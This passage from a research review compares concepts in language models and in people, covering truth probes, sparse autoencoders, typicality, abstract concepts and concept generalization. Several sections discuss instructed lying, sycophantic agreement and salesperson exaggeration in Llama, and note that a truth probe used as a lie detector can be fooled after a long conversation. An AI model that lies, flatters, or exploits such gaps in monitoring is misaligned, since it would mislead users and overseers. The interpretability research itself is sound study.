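The activations changed along with the answers. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because one of the "correct" answers about consciousness is that the model has no subjective experiences, which some people dispute.

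The reversal was similar when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

Fiction had much less effect than the conversations. After the model wrote a story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions on that topic barely changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious.

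### A changed concept or a different role

The concept of truth itself seems to have stayed the same, since the direction still sorted the general facts correctly and only certain claims moved from one side to the other. If the direction had reversed its meaning, the general facts should have flipped too, as they did on opposite day with the first probe.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. In another test, they gave Gemma a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. They also extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin a long way back towards the correct answers, though not above zero.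 A lasting change in the model's knowledge probably wouldn't reverse within one exchange. The weak effect of stories also fits this interpretation, since an assistant that has written a story isn't playing a character who believes it.

The role reading also fits Ying and colleagues' finding that the same probes work on facts about the world and on facts about Frodo. It is harder to reconcile with Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, in which training a Llama model to answer as Darwin hardly changed how it represented Darwin's false beliefs. The two studies differ in the model, the topics and how they set up the role, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

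Under either reading, a probe used as a lie detector would classify the claims about chakras as true. Steering can also go wrong. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" with no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same direction pushed it towards "no" on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, the direction worked much the same before and after the conversation.

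The study covers only a few conversations. Its probes also read the activations after the answer has appeared, so they can't show that the model used this direction to choose an answer.

### Directions that rotate between layers

A truth direction can also reverse while the model processes a single prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about whether statements were true. At each layer, they calculated a truth direction for each instruction, as the difference of means between true and false statements. The two directions were almost parallel when they first emerged, but from about layer 9 they turned away from each other and ended up nearly opposite.

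The pattern held for many ways of telling the model to lie. It also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion and when it played a salesperson with an incentive to exaggerate. The rotation isn't specific to truth, since a left–right direction also rotated when the model had to describe a scene from another person's point of view.

A simple explanation is that the late layers prepare the word that the model is about to write, and lying swaps "True" and "False". The control condition doesn't obviously fit this explanation. It used statements that the model got wrong in at least eight out of ten attempts, so those answers were also the reverse of the truth, but true and false statements separated less clearly and didn't line up along a single direction.

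Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones. This both changed the answers and rotated the direction, while copying the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. The lie and the rotation therefore seem to have a common cause, but the experiment doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie.

When Llama lies on instruction, its earlier layers still represent true and false statements as they do when it is honest. In Gemma's conversations, however, the reversal already appears in the first layers where the probe works. This comparison suggests that Gemma's claims about chakras aren't a lie added on top of a correct representation, but it can't establish this because the models and prompts differed.

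### How context moves ordinary concepts

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how context changes the activations of about 1,000 ordinary words. They recorded each word's activation in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and in five others, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of …". Subtracting the neutral activation from the activation in another prompt gives the word's displacement, which is how far and in what direction that context moves the activation.

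The same context moved different words in different directions. The strongest direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in displacement, so a single steering vector for "think about how this looks and feels" would miss most of the prompt's effect. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value.

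Different models moved the words in related ways. Suppose we want to predict how "violin" moves in Llama, and in Qwen its displacement has a similarity of 0.8 with that of "cello" and 0.2 with that of "hammer". If Llama moves "cello" by (2, 0) and "hammer" by (0, 1), the prediction for "violin" is the weighted average:

[0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1)] / (0.8 + 0.2) = (1.6, 0.2)

Such predictions made with weights from a Qwen model were better than chance in all three other models that Hu and colleagues tested. When they shuffled the weights, the predictions were no better than chance.

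They conclude that concepts are flexible because context moves each one differently, and stable because the relations among them remain consistent. Most of their evidence doesn't test the claim about stability, because their main comparisons keep the context the same and change the model. These comparisons show that different models respond to context in similar ways, but not that the relations within one model survive a change of context. In Gemma's conversations, one such relation did change when claims about chakras moved from the false side of the truth direction to the true side.

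### How much people's concepts shift

Psychologists have had a similar debate about people since the 1980s. Much of it concerns typicality, or how good an example of a category people judge something to be. Eleanor Rosch reported in the 1970s that people largely agree on it. But her statistic compared the average ratings of groups, and averages become more stable as groups grow, even if the individuals disagree. In 1987, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared individuals instead. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reviews his figures along with those of Francis Bellezza, who asked people to list examples of categories and properties of things. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

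| Task | Same person, later | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating typicality | About 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Listing examples of a category | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Listing properties | About 0.50 | About 0.20 |

Context changes people's judgements too. People judge coffee and tea to be more typical beverages after a sentence about secretaries gossiping over a drink during their morning break. American students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, but swans and peacocks when asked to take a Chinese one.

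In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) propose that people may construct every concept anew each time they use it, from whatever the situation brings to mind, so that "no idea is ever the same twice" and the stability of concepts is an illusion. Such situational concepts can also differ between people. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) give the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". One person may think of cartoons and bright colours, and another of bold shapes and less text.

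Scott argues that concepts are stable. The students who took a Chinese point of view may have been judging a different concept, "bird from a Chinese point of view", while their concept of a bird stayed the same. This explanation is much like the role reading of Gemma's conversations and about as hard to test. Scott also notes that people mostly contradict themselves about middling examples, where a seven-point scale gives them room to change their answer. In Scott's experiment, one group rated whole lists of items from the same category, and another saw items from ten categories one at a time in random order. If people build a category from the items around it, the two groups should disagree. Scott reports that the results support the traditional view that concepts are stable.

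A later review, *Typicality stable structures and flexible functions*, argues that both sides are partly right, because what people store in memory is fairly stable but the part they use depends on the task. This distinction is unusually clear in language models, because their weights stay fixed during a conversation and only the activations change.

### How far individuals differ

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in 100 to 150 characters. They used a language model to turn each definition into a vector, and compared every pair of people by cosine similarity. The average similarity between two people's definitions was about 0.69 for a jacket and about 0.57 for a plant. When one person defined a rose and the other a flower, the average was 0.60. Two people's definitions of a plant therefore differed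 slightly more than their definitions of these two different but related concepts.

Some of this must come from word choice. Durstewitz and Buehler tested whether a person's definition of a concept helps predict how they apply it. For each concept, people chose which of two descriptions better fitted their own understanding. For "plant", for example, they chose between a tall oak in a forest and a small potted orchid. Picking the description closest to the person's own definition matched their choice 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when using somebody else's definition. The definitions contain some personal information, but only a little that helps predict these choices.

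They also found that between 65% and 73% of the variation in distance came from particular people being far from everyone else, which they interpret as individual distinctiveness. However, each person defined each concept only once, and a single oddly worded definition would also be far from all the others. Four fifths of the participants weren't native English speakers, which could add to differences in wording.

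### One model is not a population

Asking one model a question many times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking many people. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had 108 people rate somebody's ability from 1 to 5 after reading sentences like "Even Mike can bake a cake" or "Only Mike can bake a cake". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even", which suggests that baking a cake is easy, and 4.31 for "only". Llama 3.3 70B rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale. Its ratings averaged 1.41 for "even", and it gave every "only" sentence a 5.

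Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, didn't help. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds between two tokens with their square root, so a model that favours "5" over "4" by 10,000 to 1 still favours it by 100 to 1. Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated samples show noise around one fixed judgement, whereas differences between people reflect different interpretations.

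Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to simulate a population by giving models personas with different ages, jobs and home towns. In one task, the simulated people chose a colour for each of 199 words, twice. For each word, the diversity score compares how much individuals differ from themselves with how much they differ from each other:

diversity = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

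If a person's two colours for "fame" are 10 units apart and different people's colours are 30 apart, that person contributes 20/√2, or about 14, to the score. If everyone draws from the same range of colours, the two distances are equal and the score is 0. Real people averaged 15.8, and every model scored much lower. The models mostly gave "fame" and "jealousy" the colours associated with them in English phrases, gold and green. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people clicked on colours they could see and the models had to write colour codes.

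In the second task, people and simulated people judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Two people chosen at random agree on a concept only about half the time, and their answers fall into groups, which suggests that people hold several different versions of the concept. The simulated people disagreed at least as often, but their answers mostly didn't form such groups, so their disagreement was closer to random noise.

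Murthy and colleagues also compared five pairs of models. One model in each pair had received alignment training, which uses people's or another model's preferences between answers. The aligned models were generally less diverse on both tasks, although the Gemma pair was a partial exception. All ten models had 7 billion weights and date from 2023 or 2024, and it is unknown whether the effect holds in larger models. If it does, part of the sameness of chatbots' concepts comes from alignment training rather than from tokens or the original training text.

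### Unstable tools

Some apparent instability comes from the method of measurement. Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case, because researchers can train several on the same unchanged model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a dictionary item as shared if its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other autoencoder. Only 30% of items were shared for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 items, compared with 42% for a much smaller model and dictionary. Even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of an autoencoder's items appeared in none of the others. Some of these had sensible descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

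The share depends heavily on the settings. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of items were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A figure of 30% is therefore weak evidence of how stable the model's own concepts are.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to study what unstable features do. Removing these features hardly affected the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones harmed them much more. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words or to punctuation, whereas stable ones more often respond to phrases or groups of related meanings.

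The unstable items differ from run to run, but together they cover much the same part of the activation space. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67 or −0.33, so no item counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets can describe every point in the region equally well.

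It isn't always clear whether instability comes from the tool or the model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the items active at a noun such as "shovel" with those active at the same noun after adjectives such as "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original items should stay active and new ones should be added. The set of active items changed considerably more than the concept did in people's judgment. Wide autoencoders could pass this test on artificial data with known features. The failure on real text might come from the autoencoder, or the model might represent a yellow shovel as more than "yellow" plus "shovel".

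The same doubt applies to the reversals in conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on general questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt, but not on the long conversations. As in Jayabahu's experiments, training a probe on more varied examples, in this case many such conversations, might still reveal a direction that separates true from false claims about chakras.

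## How much a concept covers in models and in people

Eleanor Rosch explained typicality by proposing that people organise a category such as "bird" around its best examples, or prototypes, rather than around a list of features that every member shares. A robin is closer to the prototype than a penguin is. If a model's concept of a bird covers what a person's does, the two should match on which things are birds and which birds are good examples.

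### Categories and their best examples

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of agreement in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, and took vectors for the items from more than 40 open models with up to 72 billion weights. They then grouped each model's vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each item in the group whose average is closest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a 2018 model with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60.

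The agreement is less clear for the input embeddings alone. The paper reports an average of 0.45, but its detailed results list 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT and less than 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, and it doesn't explain the difference.

Shani and colleagues measured how similar an item is to its category in a model, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. Most rank correlations were below 0.2. The table shows results for the input embeddings, averaged over each item's tokens.

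| Model | Tokens per item | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | Whole words | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.65 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.65 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Shani and colleagues suggest that BERT and word2vec do better because they were trained to produce good representations rather than to generate text. They also state that tokenization doesn't correlate with the results, but their only evidence is that most of the vocabularies overlap by more than 60%. BERT is the exception, sharing less than 16% of its tokens with any other group. RoBERTa is similar to BERT in design and size but splits the items into more tokens, and its correlations are close to zero.

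Tokenization may therefore matter here, since averaging the embeddings of word pieces skips the detokenization that gives a split word its meaning. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 7B splits the items into as few tokens as Gemma 2 9B but does worse. Correlations were also mostly lower at the layer with the best categories, where a model has usually combined the pieces of each word. But Shani and colleagues averaged over all the pieces at that layer too, instead of using the last piece, which carries most of the word's combined meaning.

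Training data also seem to matter. In English, larger models did not match the human categories better than smaller ones, but they did when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller amount of training text in those languages.

### Whether models compress concepts more than people do

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts efficiently, while people keep richer and less efficient ones. They score a way of grouping N items by adding two costs, and a lower total is better:

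L = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n] + β × spread

Here n is the number of items in each group. The bracket is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β, which they set to 1, is the weight on the spread.

Suppose a model places a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 5 and a salmon at 6 on a line. K-means would put the penguin with the salmon, but people would put it with the other birds.

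| Grouping | Bits | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; salmon | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |

The human grouping looks inefficient only because the distances come from the model. If we place the penguin at 2, closer to the other birds, the human grouping scores better, at 1.31 against 3.13 for the other grouping. In the actual study, the models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups tested. We would expect roughly this result whatever people's concepts are like, because k-means forms its groups by minimising the same spread that the score penalises.

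The human categories also include deliberately marginal cases, such as a bat among the birds and a Band-Aid among the clothes, and these cases increase the spread. A fair comparison would also measure both groupings with distances taken from people's similarity judgements. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that people's concepts are richer.

### What abstract concepts bring to mind

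People can't see truth or politeness the way they can see robins and chairs. Psychologists study the content of such abstract concepts by asking people to list what comes to mind. For "sympathy", someone might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this task for 293 abstract nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, inner states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations.

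They then tested whether models and people give the same kinds of answer for the same words. For example, they correlated the share of emotional answers that people gave to each word with the share that a model gave. The last column of the table averages this correlation over the four kinds of answer.

| | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
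| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised this only to 0.391, about 40% of the ceiling. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the ceiling was 0.92 for both abstract and concrete words. The best model reached 0.37 on abstract words. Scores on concrete words were higher, between 0.36 and 0.53, but still well below the ceiling, so the gap isn't limited to abstract concepts.

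The ceiling is demanding because it describes how well two panels of people agree, not two individuals. In the second experiment, about 30 people described each word. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Chlapanis and colleagues use to adjust for panel size, relates the agreement R between panels of n people to the agreement r between individuals:

R = n r / [1 + (n − 1) r]

With R = 0.92 and n = 30, r is only about 0.29, and one person's answers would correlate with the panel's average at about √(0.29 × 0.92) = 0.52. A person who answered ten times, as each model did, would probably score somewhat higher. So a typical person would also score well below the ceiling, though closer to it than the models did. Pooling 21 different models did hardly better than using one, which suggests that a lack of variety within each model isn't the main problem.

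The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly about emotional and sensory content. In a third experiment, models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words used in both this task and the first listing task, models averaged 78% of the ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. The models' concepts therefore include much of the emotional and sensory content that is missing from their lists.

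Part of the omission seems to come from training models as assistants. With the same prompt, the base version of Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people, compared with 0.36 for the assistant version. But 49% of the base version's answers were verbal associations. Learning from images didn't obviously help, since the versions of Qwen3 that also process images did slightly worse than the text-only ones.

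Emotional content also appears in the activations. In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features that track people's ratings of how emotional or social a word is. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 directions for emotions that generalise across contexts and affect the model's behaviour. A model can apparently have and use a broad concept of an emotion but seldom mention emotions when listing what a word brings to mind.

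### Concepts worked out from descriptions

The method of measurement can also make a model's concepts look narrower than they are. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3 70B descriptions instead of single words and tested whether it could name the object described, such as "moon" for "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". After seeing 24 other descriptions paired with their words, the model named the right object 89% of the time.

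The examples showed the format and also affected which word the model gave. When the only example paired the description with a meaningless label, the model repeated the label. As Xu and colleagues added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word.

They then compared the activation from which the model names the object with several kinds of human judgement:

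| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText word vectors | Limit set by people's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | – |
| Odd one out of three pictures | 52.4% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
| Sorting objects into categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | – |
| Ratings such as animals by speed (median rank correlation) | 0.82 | – | 0.95 |

The sorting test applies Rosch's idea by assigning each object to the category with the nearest prototype. In the odd-one-out test, guessing scores 33.3%, so the model's score is a little over halfway between guessing and the limit. The model did worst when people had based their choice on colour or texture.

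Shani and colleagues measured typicality instead, and found correlations of at most 0.16 for the same model. Both results can hold, because a cheetah can be very fast without being a typical animal. Part of Llama's advantage over FastText may come from the description rather than from its stored concept, since a description rules out other meanings of a word such as "bat" and adds information about the object that FastText's single-word vectors lack. Even so, the model's activations can support much finer distinctions than its input embeddings suggest, at least for everyday objects.

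### Similarities to the brain

Xu and colleagues also used these activations to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, fitting a linear formula for each small region of the brain. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. In the areas that process vision first, vectors built from people's similarity judgements explained activity that Llama's activations did not.

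This fits the model's errors on colour and texture and suggests that text conveys such properties poorly. Xu and colleagues draw a parallel with people blind from birth, who learn about colour largely by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of what models share with the brain isn't tied to one language. The study used brain scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French, and vectors for each sentence from three versions of BERT, each trained on only one of these languages.

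They used half of the sentences to rotate one model's vectors to line up with another's. On the other half, correlations between matching sentences were on average 0.115 higher than with untrained models, and 0.154 higher in the later middle layers. The three models therefore learned structures that are only modestly similar from different texts and tokens.

Zada and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts an English listener's brain activity from the English model. It also predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners during the same sentences almost as well as that of other English listeners, except in some areas, including those that process speech sounds.

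The choice of language still made some difference. When Zada and colleagues replaced a multilingual model's vectors for English sentences with its vectors for a translation, vectors from related languages such as German predicted English listeners' brain activity better than vectors from distant ones. They also note that a professionally translated children's book probably makes languages look more alike than they are.

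Neither study shows that a model's concept covers everything a person's concept does. A formula could predict brain activity fairly well from just the broad topic of each sentence. Similarly, vision and language models can agree on broad categories while differing on the details. The models are also old, as even Llama 3 dates from 2024.

### Extending a concept from a few numbers

Breadth also depends on how far a concept extends beyond the examples it came from. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong too. After seeing 15, a person may accept 14 and 16 because they are close, or 20 and 25 because they are multiples of five.

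Psychologists explain such judgements with a Bayesian model, which weighs many possible concepts at once. For a concept h that contains |h| numbers, including all n examples seen so far,

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

P(h) is how plausible the concept was beforehand. The second factor favours small concepts, because a large one is less likely to produce exactly these examples. Suppose the only candidates are the 50 even numbers and the six powers of two from 2 to 64, and both are equally plausible at first. After the example 8, the even numbers have a probability of 11%. After 2 and 8, this drops to 1.4%. The model accepts 64 with certainty because it belongs to both concepts, but accepts 10 only with the probability it assigns to the even numbers.

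In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people's answers to 255 sets of example numbers with those of o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. After one example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. Its fit to the Bayesian model improved with more examples, and with four it was about as good as people's.

A simpler version of the Bayesian model, which ignores P(h) and picks the single concept most likely to produce the examples, explains this behaviour. Given 15, it picks the concept that contains only 15, because that concept would produce 15 every time, whereas the multiples of five would produce it one time in twenty. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), this version was 0.42 away from o1-mini and 0.66 away from people. The standard version was 0.56 away from o1-mini and 0.36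 away from people.

Bazigaran and Sohn also conclude that o1-mini relies more on mathematical rules and less on closeness than people do. The evidence for this is weaker, since the weight on rules in the best-fitting models was 1.0 for o1-mini and 0.9 for people.

The number game has no right answer, so a player who accepts only 15 isn't wrong. Each human result averages at least nine people, while o1-mini's averages ten attempts by one model. If every person picked a single concept but different people picked different ones, their average would still look like one person weighing many possibilities. Averaging across people can't explain why o1-mini hardly generalised from one example, but it may partly explain why people's answers look more flexible. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

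### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams rely on this connection. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake.

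"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes a keystone but misapplies the concept elsewhere. The term comes from the fake villages of Russian legend. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

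Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed often:

| Task | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example | About 27% |
| Producing an example | 40% |
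| Editing something into or out of the concept | 40% |

The paper reports the first figure as 0.55, on a scale where guessing would score 1. Models' later answers improved only modestly when the models had to classify several examples correctly as well as give a definition.

In a further test, models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models' concepts are incoherent. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer. But DeepSeek-R1 failed about as often as the other models in the main test, so a model can be consistent about a concept and still get it wrong.

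Mancoridis and colleagues show models making mistakes that a person who understands the concept wouldn't make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks are hard. In one, models had to judge whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy still miss instances of it.

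Tokens may also cause some of the failures. Rhymes and syllables depend on how words sound, which a model can't read directly from its tokens. A model could understand what a rhyme is and still be wrong about which words rhyme. Tokens wouldn't explain failures in game theory. Current models are far more capable than the ones in this study, so its failure rates aren't reliable estimates for them.

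### Following the rules of an invented language

Definitions and examples of rhyme are common in training text, so a model may answer correctly from memory. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reduced this problem by inventing languages with features that are rare or absent in real ones. "Stochastic parrot" is a well-known description of language models as systems that recombine text without understanding it. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without reasoning. They described the rules of the languages in English but gave no sample output.

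In one experiment, each prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some told the model to ignore the pairs and write an ordinary story, and others told it to write in a language built from them. The table shows how many of the letter pairs in a typical story were rare.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story, no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, with the list in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
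| Story in the invented language | 57% | 71% | 63% |

Being told to use the letters had a very large effect, compared with a small effect from seeing them. The base version of Llama hardly used them in either case. In another experiment, all five models added a second verb to each verb, as instructed. The two verbs were less alike in meaning when the instructions stressed that they should be unrelated. The hardest tasks were translations into an invented language, and in one of them the prompt and the answer shared no characters. Some models produced exact matches.

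Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. The results rule out the idea that models only repeat nearby symbols or familiar word sequences. They are weaker evidence that a model's concepts apply far beyond its training text, because that text contains many instructions, codes and invented languages from which a model could learn how to follow a new rule. People would probably make mistakes on these tasks too, especially when writing twenty sentences in an unfamiliar language.

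These tasks also state the rule, whereas players of the number game have to work it out. A model may be able to apply an unfamiliar concept described to it, yet be less likely than a person to guess one from a single example. Testing the same current models and the same people on both kinds of task would show whether this difference is real.
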